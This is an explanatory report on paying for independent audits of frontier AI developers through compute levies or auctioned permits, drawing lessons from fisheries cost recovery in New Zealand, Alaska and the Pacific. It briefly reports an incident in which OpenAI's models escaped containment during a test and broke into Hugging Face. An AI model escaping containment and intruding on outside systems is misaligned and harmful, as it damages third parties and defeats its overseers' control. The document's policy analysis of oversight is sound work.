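# Paying for independent AI audits with levies or auctions on compute

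## Who pays for AI audits now, and what would a compute charge change?

A compute charge would pay for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A government, or an independent body with legal powers, would charge these companies for the computing power they use, put the money into a common fund and pay auditors from it. The companies would still bear the cost, but they would not choose the auditors or pay them directly. The charge could be a levy at a fixed rate, or the state could sell a limited number of permits. Such charges have long been used in fisheries and pollution control, but there is almost no experience with them in AI.

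*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in operations, chip-hours or installed chips. Running 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 chip-hours. A *developer* is a company that builds the most capable of these systems. An *audit* is an outside body's check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. For example, an auditor might read internal logs to find out whether a developer ran the safety tests it announced. A journalist trying out the public chatbot is not doing an audit, because the chatbot is open to anyone.

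Under *auditee-pays*, the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies commonly do with financial auditors. *Capture* occurs when an auditor, fund or regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it oversees, for example when an auditor softens a finding in the hope of winning next year's contract. A *levy* is a compulsory charge at a set rate, such as one cent per chip-hour. A *tradable permit* is a right to use a limited amount of something, and its holder may sell that right. A developer with permits for a billion chip-hours that needs only half of them could sell the rest to a rival.

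### Testing a model and auditing a company

Much of what is called AI auditing is model testing. Evaluators give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do (in hacking or biology, for example) or whether it misbehaves. Other evaluations look at a company's safety protocols, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit should add. Its contributors include staff of several organisations that test AI systems and would presumably gain from a larger audit budget. It proposes that auditors verify specific claims, such as a developer's figure for the compute used in a training run, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information.

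Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the company as a whole because a model can pass its tests while the organisation around it fails. Thieves may copy the model, managers may overrule the safety team, and an unreleased system may do harm inside the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to test one component and then draw a conclusion about the whole.

Two pieces of work by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, show the difference between testing a model and judging a company's reasoning about its risks. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. In October, it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's own risk report.

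Work of the second sort is rare. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of any developer's safety culture, and they thought the two highest levels, at which an auditor could begin to rule out deception by the company, were not yet feasible. Both evaluators and AI companies told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as people intend. Some of any new budget would therefore have to go toward working out how to do audits.

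### Philanthropists, developers and taxpayers

Assessment organisations get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Taxpayers fund the government institutes.

METR is the best-known example of donor funding. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. Donor funding keeps developers from controlling the evaluator's fee, but METR's independence is still disputed. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned it because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.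 Donors with no connection to any developer may be hard to find because the field is so small and rich.

The clearest recent example of an AI company paying for its own audit is a deal reported by AFP. In September 2026, Anthropic engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models from inside the company. Anthropic funds the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least US$1 billion in it over five years.

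The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No developer pays them, and they have knowledge of intelligence and cybersecurity that private evaluators mostly lack. But they too need a developer's invitation, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the work as voluntary. Giving these institutes more tax money would be an alternative to levies. Brundage and colleagues would instead have private auditors do the work while governments set and enforce the rules. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that oversight of AI should not rest with a single institution.

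In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) called the present funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable". Many assessors are small, so repeat business from one developer matters a great deal to them. Some of their experts hold shares in the companies under review, often because they used to work there and cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work there later. A compute charge would address the reliance on repeat business, but shareholdings and job prospects would still require conflict-of-interest rules.

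In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the firms they assess may drift into rubber-stamping, and they list alternatives:

- insurers could pay the auditors;
- a regulator could administer a funding pool;
- business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay;
- an industry body or independent entity could administer an industry-wide levy;
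- a hybrid could combine several of these.

They single out payment by insurers or regulators for particular attention, and add that in some cases even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of auditing. They recommend none of these models because they find little empirical evidence on how well any of them works. They call for urgent research, and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Their list doesn't specify what an industry-wide levy would be charged on, such as compute or revenue.

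### Influence without a fee

A developer that pays its evaluators nothing still decides which of them get access, when, for how long and to which systems. It negotiates with each one separately, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and sometimes it does not name the evaluators it used. When the next model is ready, it decides whether to ask them back. Brundage and colleagues conclude that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind new state laws on AI auditors, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she described their position as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is secondhand, and she is a politician with a case to make,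 but it fits the incentives.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous and reduce the confidence they deserve.

Control over publication is the strongest of these forms of influence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI denied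 seeking approval over full texts and said that it redacts confidential material. Developers have reason to worry about confidentiality, since an evaluator who works inside one company could carry its secrets to the next, but the same information is sometimes both a trade secret and a fact about risk.

A company can influence an audit without paying for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to help establish what had happened, and METR told CNBC (2026) that it took no payment. Even so, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relayed Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, though the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stood. Better terms are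 possible without payment. For its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier that year, METR (2026) let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approve which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control.

A levy alone may not make auditors independent. METR already works without fees, yet it still has to negotiate access to developers. Even if a fund paid for every audit in the industry, auditors could still face that problem unless the law creating the fund also required developers to admit them.

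### The promises of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies to make a slowdown verifiable. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko (2026) reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access.

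Neither pledge came with a settled way of paying. When Anthropic announced the Faculty deal, CNBC reported, it said that it would fund the work itself given the urgency, but that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. One of the largest prospective payers has therefore endorsed a pooled fund in principle, but it has not said who should pay into the fund, at what rate, or who should run it. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details later.

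The most concrete result so far came on 15 October, when Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly, without revealing what they cover. METR had planned to use its own funding for the work.

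Anthropic is sorting its other evaluators into tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR's tier has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider promoting it after its current review. These terms are generous by past standards, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who moves up.

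Paying evaluators directly is in tension with some of the proposed principles for independence. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Whether Faculty meets that test while Anthropic pays for its work depends on how dependence is defined; a firm of Accenture's size could presumably survive losing this client, but a small nonprofit might not. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Their minimum conditions, as AFP summarised them, exclude ownership by developers, other significant business with them and any reward that depends on the findings, so a flat fee from the developer would be allowed.

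However they are funded, embedded evaluators may also find it harder to criticise staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The White House accord of 29 September is vaguer than the pledges. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary document. According to NPR, they undertook to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted that the accord left open how to fund these outsiders, how much they may see and to whom they report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, added in November that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She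 runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would suit her business, but her example is fair. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, and nothing in the accord as she describes it would rule that out.

### The scheme in four steps

A compute charge would replace these bilateral arrangements with a standing one.

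1. Charge compute. A public body sets a rate per unit, or sells permits, and collects from everyone above some size. A developer that runs 100,000 chips around the clock for a year uses 876 million chip-hours; at an illustrative one cent each, it would owe $8.76 million.
2. Pool the money. All payments go into one fund, so that no auditor can trace its fee to a particular developer and no developer can cut off a particular auditor by withholding payment.
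3. Appoint auditors independently. The fund assigns an auditor to each developer, by rotation, by lot or on merit, and the developer has to accept the choice.
4. Publish the findings. The auditor reports under standard terms, with redactions on grounds fixed in advance and open to challenge.

The first two steps change where the money comes from. The third stops developers from choosing a lenient auditor, and the fourth stops them from withholding a critical report. A country could adopt the last two by law without charging for compute, and have developers pay the assigned auditor's bill. A levy would leave most of the present problem in place if its proceeds went to auditors the developers chose. The charge adds funding that continues when donors lose interest or a developer falls out with its evaluators.

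| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | What access rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Donors | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic's consent |
| Contractor (Faculty at Anthropic) | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic's consent |
| Government institute (UK AISI, US CAISI) | Taxpayers | The government | The developer's consent |
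| Compute fund (proposed) | Developers, through the charge | The fund | Law, if the statute grants a right of entry |

### Why compute, and to what end

Compute attracts interest as a basis for charges because it is unusually easy to find. It consists of physical chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Because it is expensive, its owners keep careful count of it, and a small percentage of the bill would raise a useful sum. A few companies hold much of it, so there would be few accounts to inspect. Cloud providers already measure its use because they bill customers by the hour.

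Brundage and colleagues consider which developers should face audits. They argue that capability is what matters for risk, but that imperfect proxies such as compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also describe how a proxy can become outdated. Early rules on advanced AI were based on the compute that developers used for pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of building a language model. Later training by trial and reward, and the compute a model uses while answering, have since become more important. A charge on pre-training alone would miss these stages and encourage developers to shift work into them.

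A charge on all chip-hours avoids the trap, but it also falls on people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, such as a laboratory simulating proteins on the same hardware. Exempting them means finding out what each chip was doing, which is much harder than counting hours. Brundage and colleagues regard compute accounting, the tracking of what computing power is used for, as technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to take developers' figures on trust. Hours are easier to count when the chips belong to a cloud provider that sends invoices than when a developer owns its data centres.

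A compute charge can aim to raise money, which favours a low rate, or to restrain the use of compute, which favours a high one. Revenue equals the rate multiplied by the quantity that people still use once they have to pay it. If a chip-hour costs $2 and developers use a billion of them, a levy of one cent raises the price by half a per cent, changes nobody's plans and brings in about $10 million. A levy of $2 doubles the price. If use then fell by 40 per cent, the levy would bring in $1.2 billion, far more than the illustrative audit budget, but it would also become a tool for slowing AI development and attract opposition for that reason. At some higher rate, revenue would start to fall because too little use would remain to charge.

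With auctioned permits, the government sets the total amount of compute rather than the price, which depends on bids. A tight cap limits compute use directly. Revenue depends on what buyers bid that year, and may be close to zero if the cap is too loose to limit use.

A low, steady charge suits an audit fund best. Even that would give the fund a financial interest in compute growing, because its income would rise with every new data centre. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators partly to confirm that developers had really slowed down. If slowing down meant using less compute, it would cut the budget of auditors funded by a levy per chip-hour.

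## How do fisheries charge quota owners for monitoring and enforcement?

New Zealand pays for the monitoring of its fisheries in a way that mostly avoids tying the budget to the industry's growth. Each year the government decides which services to provide, works out what they will cost, and sets whatever rate will bring in the money. This is *cost recovery*: charging an industry what it costs the state to manage and monitor it. New Zealand has charged its fishing industry on this basis since 1994, and fishers, officials and environmentalists have argued over most parts of it since. (Sums for New Zealand are in New Zealand dollars.)

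### From a catch limit to a tradable share

A quota system limits how much of a fish stock people may take in a year. New Zealand calls this limit the total allowable catch. The government sets part of it aside for recreational and Māori customary fishing, and the rest is the commercial limit. *Quota* is a tradable right to a share of the commercial limit.

Each New Zealand fish stock has 100 million quota shares, so someone with five million of them holds 5 per cent. If the commercial limit is 1,000 tonnes, that holding lets them catch 50 tonnes a year. If the government cuts the limit to 800 tonnes, they can catch 40. Owners can sell their shares, or keep them and sell the right to a year's catch. As a result, the company that owns the quota is often not the one that catches the fish.

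When New Zealand introduced its quota system in 1986, it gave most of the quota free to existing fishers, in proportion to their past catches. Some governments have sold fishing rights instead. Giving quota away raises no money for monitoring, so a recurring charge has to fund it.

At first that charge was a "resource rental", a price for commercial access to the fish. The government replaced it with cost-recovery levies in 1994, with the industry's support, according to a press release from the Environmental Law Initiative, a charity that is suing the government over the levies. Scoop published the release as *Government Faces Legal Challenge For Under-Resourcing Of Fisheries Conservation And Research*.

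The fishing industry had an obvious reason to prefer the new cost-recovery levy to a rental. A rental reflects what the fish are worth, so it can raise far more than the state spends on fisheries, whereas a levy can't lawfully exceed the cost of the services for long. For the same reason, AI developers would probably prefer a compute charge limited to the cost of audits over one meant to capture some of the value of AI.

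### Who ought to pay

The levies rest on Part 14 of the Fisheries Act 1996. Section 262 of the Act contains principles for deciding who pays for what, and the Environmental Law Initiative's *Statement of Claim* (2024) summarises the ones that matter most here:

- people who benefit from harvesting fish pay for services that manage the harvest;
- people who benefit from the work of observers, who sail on fishing vessels and record what happens, pay for the observers;
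- people who cause a risk to the aquatic environment pay for services that avoid or repair the harm.

All of this applies only "so far as practicable". The principles usually assign costs to the same companies, but not always. No fisher benefits from a survey of dolphins, so taxpayers would pay for it under the benefit principle alone. Under the risk principle, the fishing industry pays because dolphins die in its nets. The risk principle also suits AI audits better. A developer may gain something from a favourable audit, but the main beneficiaries are the people whom an unsafe system would harm, and it would be odd to charge them.

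The Act turns these principles into charges in two stages. First, the government makes rules that fix the industry's share of each type of cost. Then, every year, it makes levy orders that set the amounts. The minister may recommend a levy order only if satisfied that it is consistent with the rules. A minister who wants a lower levy can therefore look for savings or cut services, but can't simply make taxpayers cover costs that the rules assign to the industry.

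The New Zealand Legislation's *Fisheries (Cost Recovery) Rules 2001* (2001), in the version of December 2024, divide the costs as follows:

| Service | Industry's share | How stocks split that share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detecting offences, apart from anything to do with cameras | 100% | By market value |
| Observers | 100% | By days observers spend at sea |
| Checking catch reports | 100% | By market value |
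| Running the quota register and other administration | 100% | By market value |
| Research on the size of a stock with both a total and a commercial limit | Commercial limit ÷ total limit | The stock pays for its own research |
| Research on protected species | Commercial fishing's share of the estimated human risk to the species, or 50% if nobody has estimated it | By market value, or only among the stocks that cause most of the risk |
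| Deep-sea research on the effects of bottom trawling, for fisheries services | One third, up to about $333,000 a year | By market value, or only among the stocks that cause most of the risk |

In New Zealand, the fishing industry pays the full cost of policing and observers. It shares the cost of research with the state where other people also use the fish or the public has an interest in the result.

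Some of these formulas have weaknesses. The one for seabird research can give the industry a financial reason to prefer that nobody estimates how much risk fishing poses to a bird. Suppose commercial fishing poses 80 per cent of the human risk to a species. The industry pays half the cost of research on that species until someone estimates the risk, and 80 per cent afterwards. The formula for deep-sea research limits how much the industry pays. Once the research costs more than $1 million a year, the industry's percentage falls so that its payment stays at a third of a million dollars, and the Crown pays the rest.

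The chief executive of the ministry can also identify stocks as "risk exacerbators" and charge only the quota owners for those stocks for work on the harm in their area. A fishery that catches no albatrosses then doesn't pay for albatross research. An AI audit fund could similarly charge developers more if their systems need more scrutiny, but somebody would have to decide which systems those are, and the developers would almost certainly contest the decision.

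### A levy, worked through

This example applies the method of the 2001 Rules to an invented stock and invented costs. The stock has a total catch limit of 1,250 tonnes, of which 1,000 tonnes are for commercial fishers. The fish sell for $5 a kilogram at the dock, so the commercial catch is worth $5 million. All the country's stocks together are worth $500 million.

| Service | Cost | This stock's part | Amount |
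|---|---|---|---|
| Policing, catch reports and administration for all stocks | $12 million | $5 million ÷ $500 million = 1% | $120,000 |
| Observers for all stocks | $8 million | 40 of 8,000 sea days = 0.5% | $40,000 |
| Research on this stock | $100,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,250 tonnes = 80% | $80,000 |
| Total | | | $240,000 |

The levy is this total of $240,000 divided by the commercial limit of 1,000 tonnes, or $240 a tonne. An owner with 5 per cent of the shares, equivalent to 50 tonnes, owes $12,000 a year.

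Owners pay a levy on every share they own, in monthly instalments, according to *About the levies* by Fisheries New Zealand, the part of the Ministry for Primary Industries that manages fishing. In this example, the instalment is $1,000. Because the levy is charged on shares, an owner pays it even in a month when no boat goes out. For a few species outside the quota system, such as albacore and skipjack tuna, fishers pay an annual levy on the weight they land.

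When the charge is based on quota shares rather than catch, the state can bill owners from the register it already keeps, and they can't lower the bill by underreporting their catch. The nearest equivalent in AI is a charge on installed chips, which a company would owe whether or not it ran them. But no government keeps a register of compute rights like New Zealand's quota register, so someone would have to build one first.

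The charge per tonne can rise when the commercial limit falls. Suppose the government halves the limit to 500 tonnes and leaves the other 250 tonnes unchanged. The stock's share of the general costs falls to about $60,000, its observer bill stays at $40,000, and its research bill falls to about $67,000. The total is now $167,000, or about $334 a tonne, up from $240. Quota owners in other stocks cover most of the reduction, the Crown pays a larger share of the research, and the monitoring budget stays the same.

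A compute charge could work the same way. If audits cost $20 million a year and developers use two billion chip-hours, the rate is one cent per chip-hour. If developers use only one billion, the rate rises to two cents and auditors still receive $20 million. Auditors would no longer have a financial reason to hope for more compute. However, the rate would be less predictable, and a company that kept its own use steady would pay more if its rivals cut theirs.

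### The size of the bill

Shane Jones, the minister for oceans and fisheries, set the levy for the 2024/25 fishing year at $36.3 million, according to the Environmental Law Initiative's release. The government had subtracted $3.2 million to refund the industry for earlier overcharges, so the charge for the year's services was about $39.5 million. The levy was less than 2 per cent of seafood exports, which were worth more than $2 billion according to the same release. Those exports include farmed seafood, so the burden on owners of wild-fish quota may be heavier than this comparison suggests.

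Seafood New Zealand acknowledged in *Cut to levies welcomed by Aotearoa’s under-pressure Seafood Sector* that research, observers and cameras were important, but called the industry's levy burden "huge" and said businesses would do better to invest the money in people, equipment and science. In Inside Government's *Fishing industry levies take a deep dive*, Jones accepted that levies should cover the cost of services but said they had to be "appropriate, justified and practical", and that fishers needed some relief after several years of increases.

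New Zealand cut its cost-recovery levy by nearly $5 million, according to Greenpeace, which complained in Scoop's *The Government’s War On Nature Cuts Into Ocean Conservation* that the cut put profits above the health of the ocean and reduced payments to the Department of Conservation. The Environmental Law Initiative calculated that the levy would have been $54.2 million if it had kept up with inflation. But a cost-recovery levy should follow the cost of the services, so it should fall if the state finds a cheaper way to do the same monitoring. The inflation-adjusted figure is therefore weak evidence that the levy was too low, and it doesn't show whether New Zealand was still doing the same monitoring.

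Quota owners can also object on principle that they have to pay for whatever the state decides to provide, while a company that hires its own auditor can reject an inflated quote. But monitoring is worth little if the people being monitored can refuse it. Somebody still has to check the costs, and in New Zealand much of this happens through publication and consultation. Officials list each project and its price in a workbook. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual report published and consultation open on proposed 2026–27 levies* (2026) announced a report on how the ministry had spent the 2024–25 levies and invited comments on the next set of rates.

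The Environmental Law Initiative objects that Fisheries New Zealand consulted the industry specifically before setting the 2023 levies, although the Act does not provide for this, and that the responses focused on cameras, the sector's finances and the split of costs with the Crown. If the companies that pay the levies are the main participants in the annual budget discussion, they have some influence over how closely the state monitors them, even though no company can choose its own observer.

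### Settling up afterwards

To recover its costs, the government sets a levy before the year begins, based on a forecast. Actual costs may differ, for example because a survey is cancelled or observers spend fewer days at sea than planned, so the government needs a way to correct for charging too much or too little.

For years New Zealand recovered the wrong amounts from its seafood industry. The *Fisheries Amendment Act 2004* (New Zealand Legislation, 2004) put into effect a settlement between the Crown and the industry over costs that the state had under-recovered or over-recovered between October 1994 and September 2002. Parliament had to declare 17 past levy orders valid. The Act also set a credit or an extra charge for each stock, which the minister had to apply to levies from October 2003 onwards. The largest adjustment was a credit of about $2.4 million for hoki, and one snapper stock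 was credited $1.7 million.

The credits total more than $20 million and the extra charges about $24,000. The industry clearly gained overall, but the sums were negotiated, so they don't prove exactly how much the state had overcharged. The credits also did not necessarily reach the people who had overpaid, because they lowered future levies on a stock. Someone who bought hoki quota in 2003 would have received a discount for charges that the previous owner had paid.

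The Act kept a general duty for the minister to take earlier under- and over-recovery into account when recommending future levies. This had been one of the auditor-general's concerns in 2002, when the office found that the fishing year, the Crown's financial year and the minister's timetable for setting levies did not line up, which made it hard to know what had been spent when the next levy was due. It also found that officials and the industry had not agreed how to decide which differences counted.

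The Office of the Auditor-General's follow-up audit in 2005, *Information on under- and over-recovery of costs*, reported that the fisheries ministry and the Department of Conservation were exchanging better information more quickly, including on observer days, and had written down a timetable for the annual levy in October and an adjustment in April. The ministry and the industry had also agreed on principles for correcting past errors. An industry body acknowledged in its submission that the joint working group had succeeded.

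Officials must follow the 2001 Rules as far as is reasonably practicable, but an inaccurate forecast doesn't invalidate a levy that broadly complies with them. A compute levy would need similar protection for honest errors, because AI companies' use of chips is harder to predict than a catch limit that the government itself sets. Without it, a developer could challenge the whole charge in court whenever an estimate turned out wrong.

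### Cameras

On-board cameras have reopened the argument over who pays. The previous Labour government had approved cameras for up to 300 vessels, and Fisheries New Zealand (2021) consulted on how much the industry should contribute. After the 2023 election, Jones put the programme under review, then let it continue. The NZ Herald reported that the government had contributed about $68 million by then, and that Greenpeace and the seafood industry, usually opponents, both welcomed the decision.

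For three fishing years, from 2023/24 to 2025/26, quota owners had to pay the full cost of installing and maintaining the cameras. Officials divided the cost according to the value of the fish that vessels with cameras were expected to catch, so quota owners paid nothing for stocks that these vessels weren't expected to catch. The charge covered only the hardware, and the rules excluded all camera costs from the general charge for monitoring, so the Crown had to pay for people to watch the footage.

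In September 2025 the government proposed to change this. From October 2026, quota owners would pay for the camera equipment, the review of footage and compliance work by fishery officers, and the Crown would pay for the rest (Fisheries New Zealand, *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras*, 2025). The New Zealand Gazette (2026) lists a 29 June amendment to the cost-recovery rules that may contain the new arrangement.

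Jones had earlier set a different limit, saying in Scoop's *Rollout Of Onboard Cameras To Continue* that he planned to keep the camera levies comparable with the cost of having observers on vessels. He also said that officials had found ways to make the cameras much cheaper to run. Tying the levies to the cost of observers is not quite cost recovery, because the industry's payment would depend partly on what the old method of monitoring cost. If cameras turned out to be more expensive than observers, either taxpayers would make up the difference or officials would watch less footage.

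An AI audit fund would face similar costs. Giving auditors secure computers and access to a developer's records is a bit like installing cameras on fishing boats. Paying experts to read those records would probably cost more and go on for longer. If a law charged developers for access but relied on an annual government budget to pay the experts, much of the evidence could go unread.

### Does the levy limit the monitoring?

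The most serious dispute began in June 2024, when the Environmental Law Initiative asked the High Court to review how the government had set the levies and deployed observers. The part of its claim about observers matters more for AI audits than the part about levies.

The Environmental Law Initiative first alleges that in 2023/24 the Crown wrongly paid about $2.5 million for projects that the industry should have funded, wholly or partly, under the rules. Three projects make up around 60 per cent of the sum. One is an aerial survey of Hector's dolphins that cost $518,333. The others are parts of two trawl surveys, in which scientists drag nets to estimate fish numbers. Officials charged the industry 80 per cent of each survey and the Crown 20 per cent, on the grounds that a fifth of the work served wider purposes such as understanding the marine ecosystem. The claimants reply that understanding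 the ecosystem is part of managing the harm from fishing, so the industry should pay for that too.

Both positions are reasonable, and the dispute could easily recur with AI. Part of an AI audit budget would go towards research on how to audit, and developers could argue that taxpayers should fund this research because it is general science. A government could answer that it would need much less of it if the companies weren't building such systems. If a law said only that developers must pay for "audits", courts would have to decide whether that included the research.

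Observers' planned days at sea fell by more than a fifth, from 10,467 in 2021/22 to 8,201 in 2023/24. The Department of Conservation asked for 2,223 days in 2023/24 for fisheries it considered a high priority because they overlap with protected species such as dolphins and turtles. Fisheries New Zealand approved 942. In one net fishery off the south coast of the South Island, the number fell from 266 to 48. The department wanted observers there partly because they can scan a dead penguin to find out which bird it was, which a camera can't do.

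The claimants allege that Fisheries New Zealand chose the number of observers to fit the amount it thought the industry should pay, although the levy was supposed to depend on the amount of monitoring. They also accuse officials of treating the limited number of observers as fixed when they could have hired more and raised the levy to pay for them.

These are one party's allegations, and Fisheries New Zealand had other explanations. It had agreed with the Department of Conservation that cameras would be the default in inshore fisheries, with observers for tasks that cameras couldn't do. It also said in its papers that "watchkeeping issues" on some vessels made observer days hard to deliver. In some deep-water fisheries it planned more days than the department had asked for. The fall in numbers is well documented, but the parties disagree about its cause. The cost to industry probably played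 some part, since the minister later cut the levy with the stated aim of giving the industry relief.

The court heard the case over four days in June 2026. By then the claimants put the misallocated costs at nearly $3.7 million over two years. According to the claimants' account, *High Court hearing highlights the 'shrinking pool' for fisheries research and science* (Environmental Law Initiative, 2026), seafood industry representatives argued for a narrower duty, under which the industry would pay for research on a protected species only if fishing threatens the whole population. The claimants answered that the death of an individual sea lion or dolphin in a net would then no longer count as an adverse effect of fishing. The court had not ruled when the hearing closed.

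Whatever the court decides, the case shows a weakness in funding oversight through cost recovery. Each extra day of monitoring adds to the charges on companies that can lobby the minister, while the public, which benefits from the monitoring, mostly doesn't attend levy consultations. A compute fund would be safer if someone other than the technology minister or an official trying to attract data centres decided how many audits were needed, and did so before anyone discussed the rate.

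### A ceiling on fees, and observers sent at random

The United States caps what it recovers. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, requires the government to charge for managing, collecting data on and enforcing its "catch share" programmes, which resemble New Zealand's quota system. The fee can't exceed 3 per cent of the value of the fish at first sale, so a fishery that lands $20 million worth of fish pays at most $600,000. If running the programme costs $1 million, taxpayers have to cover the other $400,000 or the government has to do less.

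The ceiling protects fishers from rising costs and lets them plan for the most they could be charged. But once costs reach it, the system behaves like a fixed levy again, and a fall in fish prices cuts enforcement funding even though the same boats are at sea. A government that promised AI developers a maximum rate per chip-hour would expose auditors to the same problem.

Alaska offers a closer parallel to the change from audited companies paying their own auditors to a common fund paying them. Before 2013, owners of fishing vessels in the North Pacific observer programme hired observers from approved companies and paid those companies directly. Many medium-sized vessels had to carry an observer for 30 per cent of their fishing days, and their operators could largely choose which days. A skipper who expected to catch a lot of prohibited fish on one trip could therefore take the observer on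 another. The smallest boats, and those fishing for halibut, carried no observers.

In 2013 the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal fisheries agency, changed how part of the fleet pays for observers. Vessels that don't need an observer on every trip now share the cost of a fee with the businesses that buy their fish. The fee is a percentage of the value of the landings. It started at 1.25 per cent and rose to 1.65 per cent in 2021, below a legal limit of 2 per cent. The agency uses the money to hire observers and randomly selects the trips or vessels they will cover. Vessels that must carry an observer on every trip still arrange and pay for their own.

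Selecting trips at random keeps them from being picked for convenience, but it can't stop a skipper from fishing differently when someone is watching, for example by avoiding places with a lot of halibut. Officials can look for signs of this by comparing the length of observed and unobserved trips, or the weight of fish landed, because buyers record landings from both. But buyers have no record of fish thrown back into the sea on an unobserved trip. AI auditors would have a similar difficulty if a developer knew in advance which training run they would examine.

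The Alaskan reform changed who pays observers, who hires them and who chooses which trips they observe. An improvement in the data could come from any of these changes, and direct payment continues on vessels that always carry an observer, where there are no trips to choose. The reform is therefore stronger evidence for taking the selection of inspections away from the inspected than for any particular way of paying. Payment does affect how willingly an industry accepts monitoring, though. Herring fishers who objected to paying for monitors took the Loper Bright case to the Supreme Court.

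## Where does the money go when a government sells permits?

New Zealand gave most of its quota away, so it needed a levy to pay for observers. A government that sells permits has money from the start, and paying the inspectors out of it seems natural. In practice, governments mostly spend the money on something else, such as public services, home insulation, electricity bills or a railway, and often charge a separate fee for oversight. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

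### Fishing days in the Pacific

Eight Pacific island states, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), sell tuna fleets the right to fish in their waters by the day. Their Vessel Day Scheme covers purse seiners, boats that surround a school of fish with a net and pull the bottom closed. The buyers include fleets from the US and other distant fishing nations.

Under PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), the states agree on a maximum number of fishing days for each year and divide the days among themselves by a confidential formula. A boat more than 80 metres long uses one and a half days for each day it fishes, and a boat under 50 metres uses half a day. Unused days expire at the end of the year. A state that goes 200 days over its allocation loses 240 days from its next allocation.

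For 2015 and 2016, the island states set a minimum price of $8,000 a day and a limit of fewer than 45,000 days a year, according to Saving Seafood. The US fleet's price was to rise from $9,380 a day to $12,600. The states' revenue rose from $60 million in 2010 to nearly $400 million in 2015, FiskerForum reported, and reached $500 million in 2018, according to SeafoodSource's *PNA posts record-setting USD 500 million in revenues for 2018* (2019).

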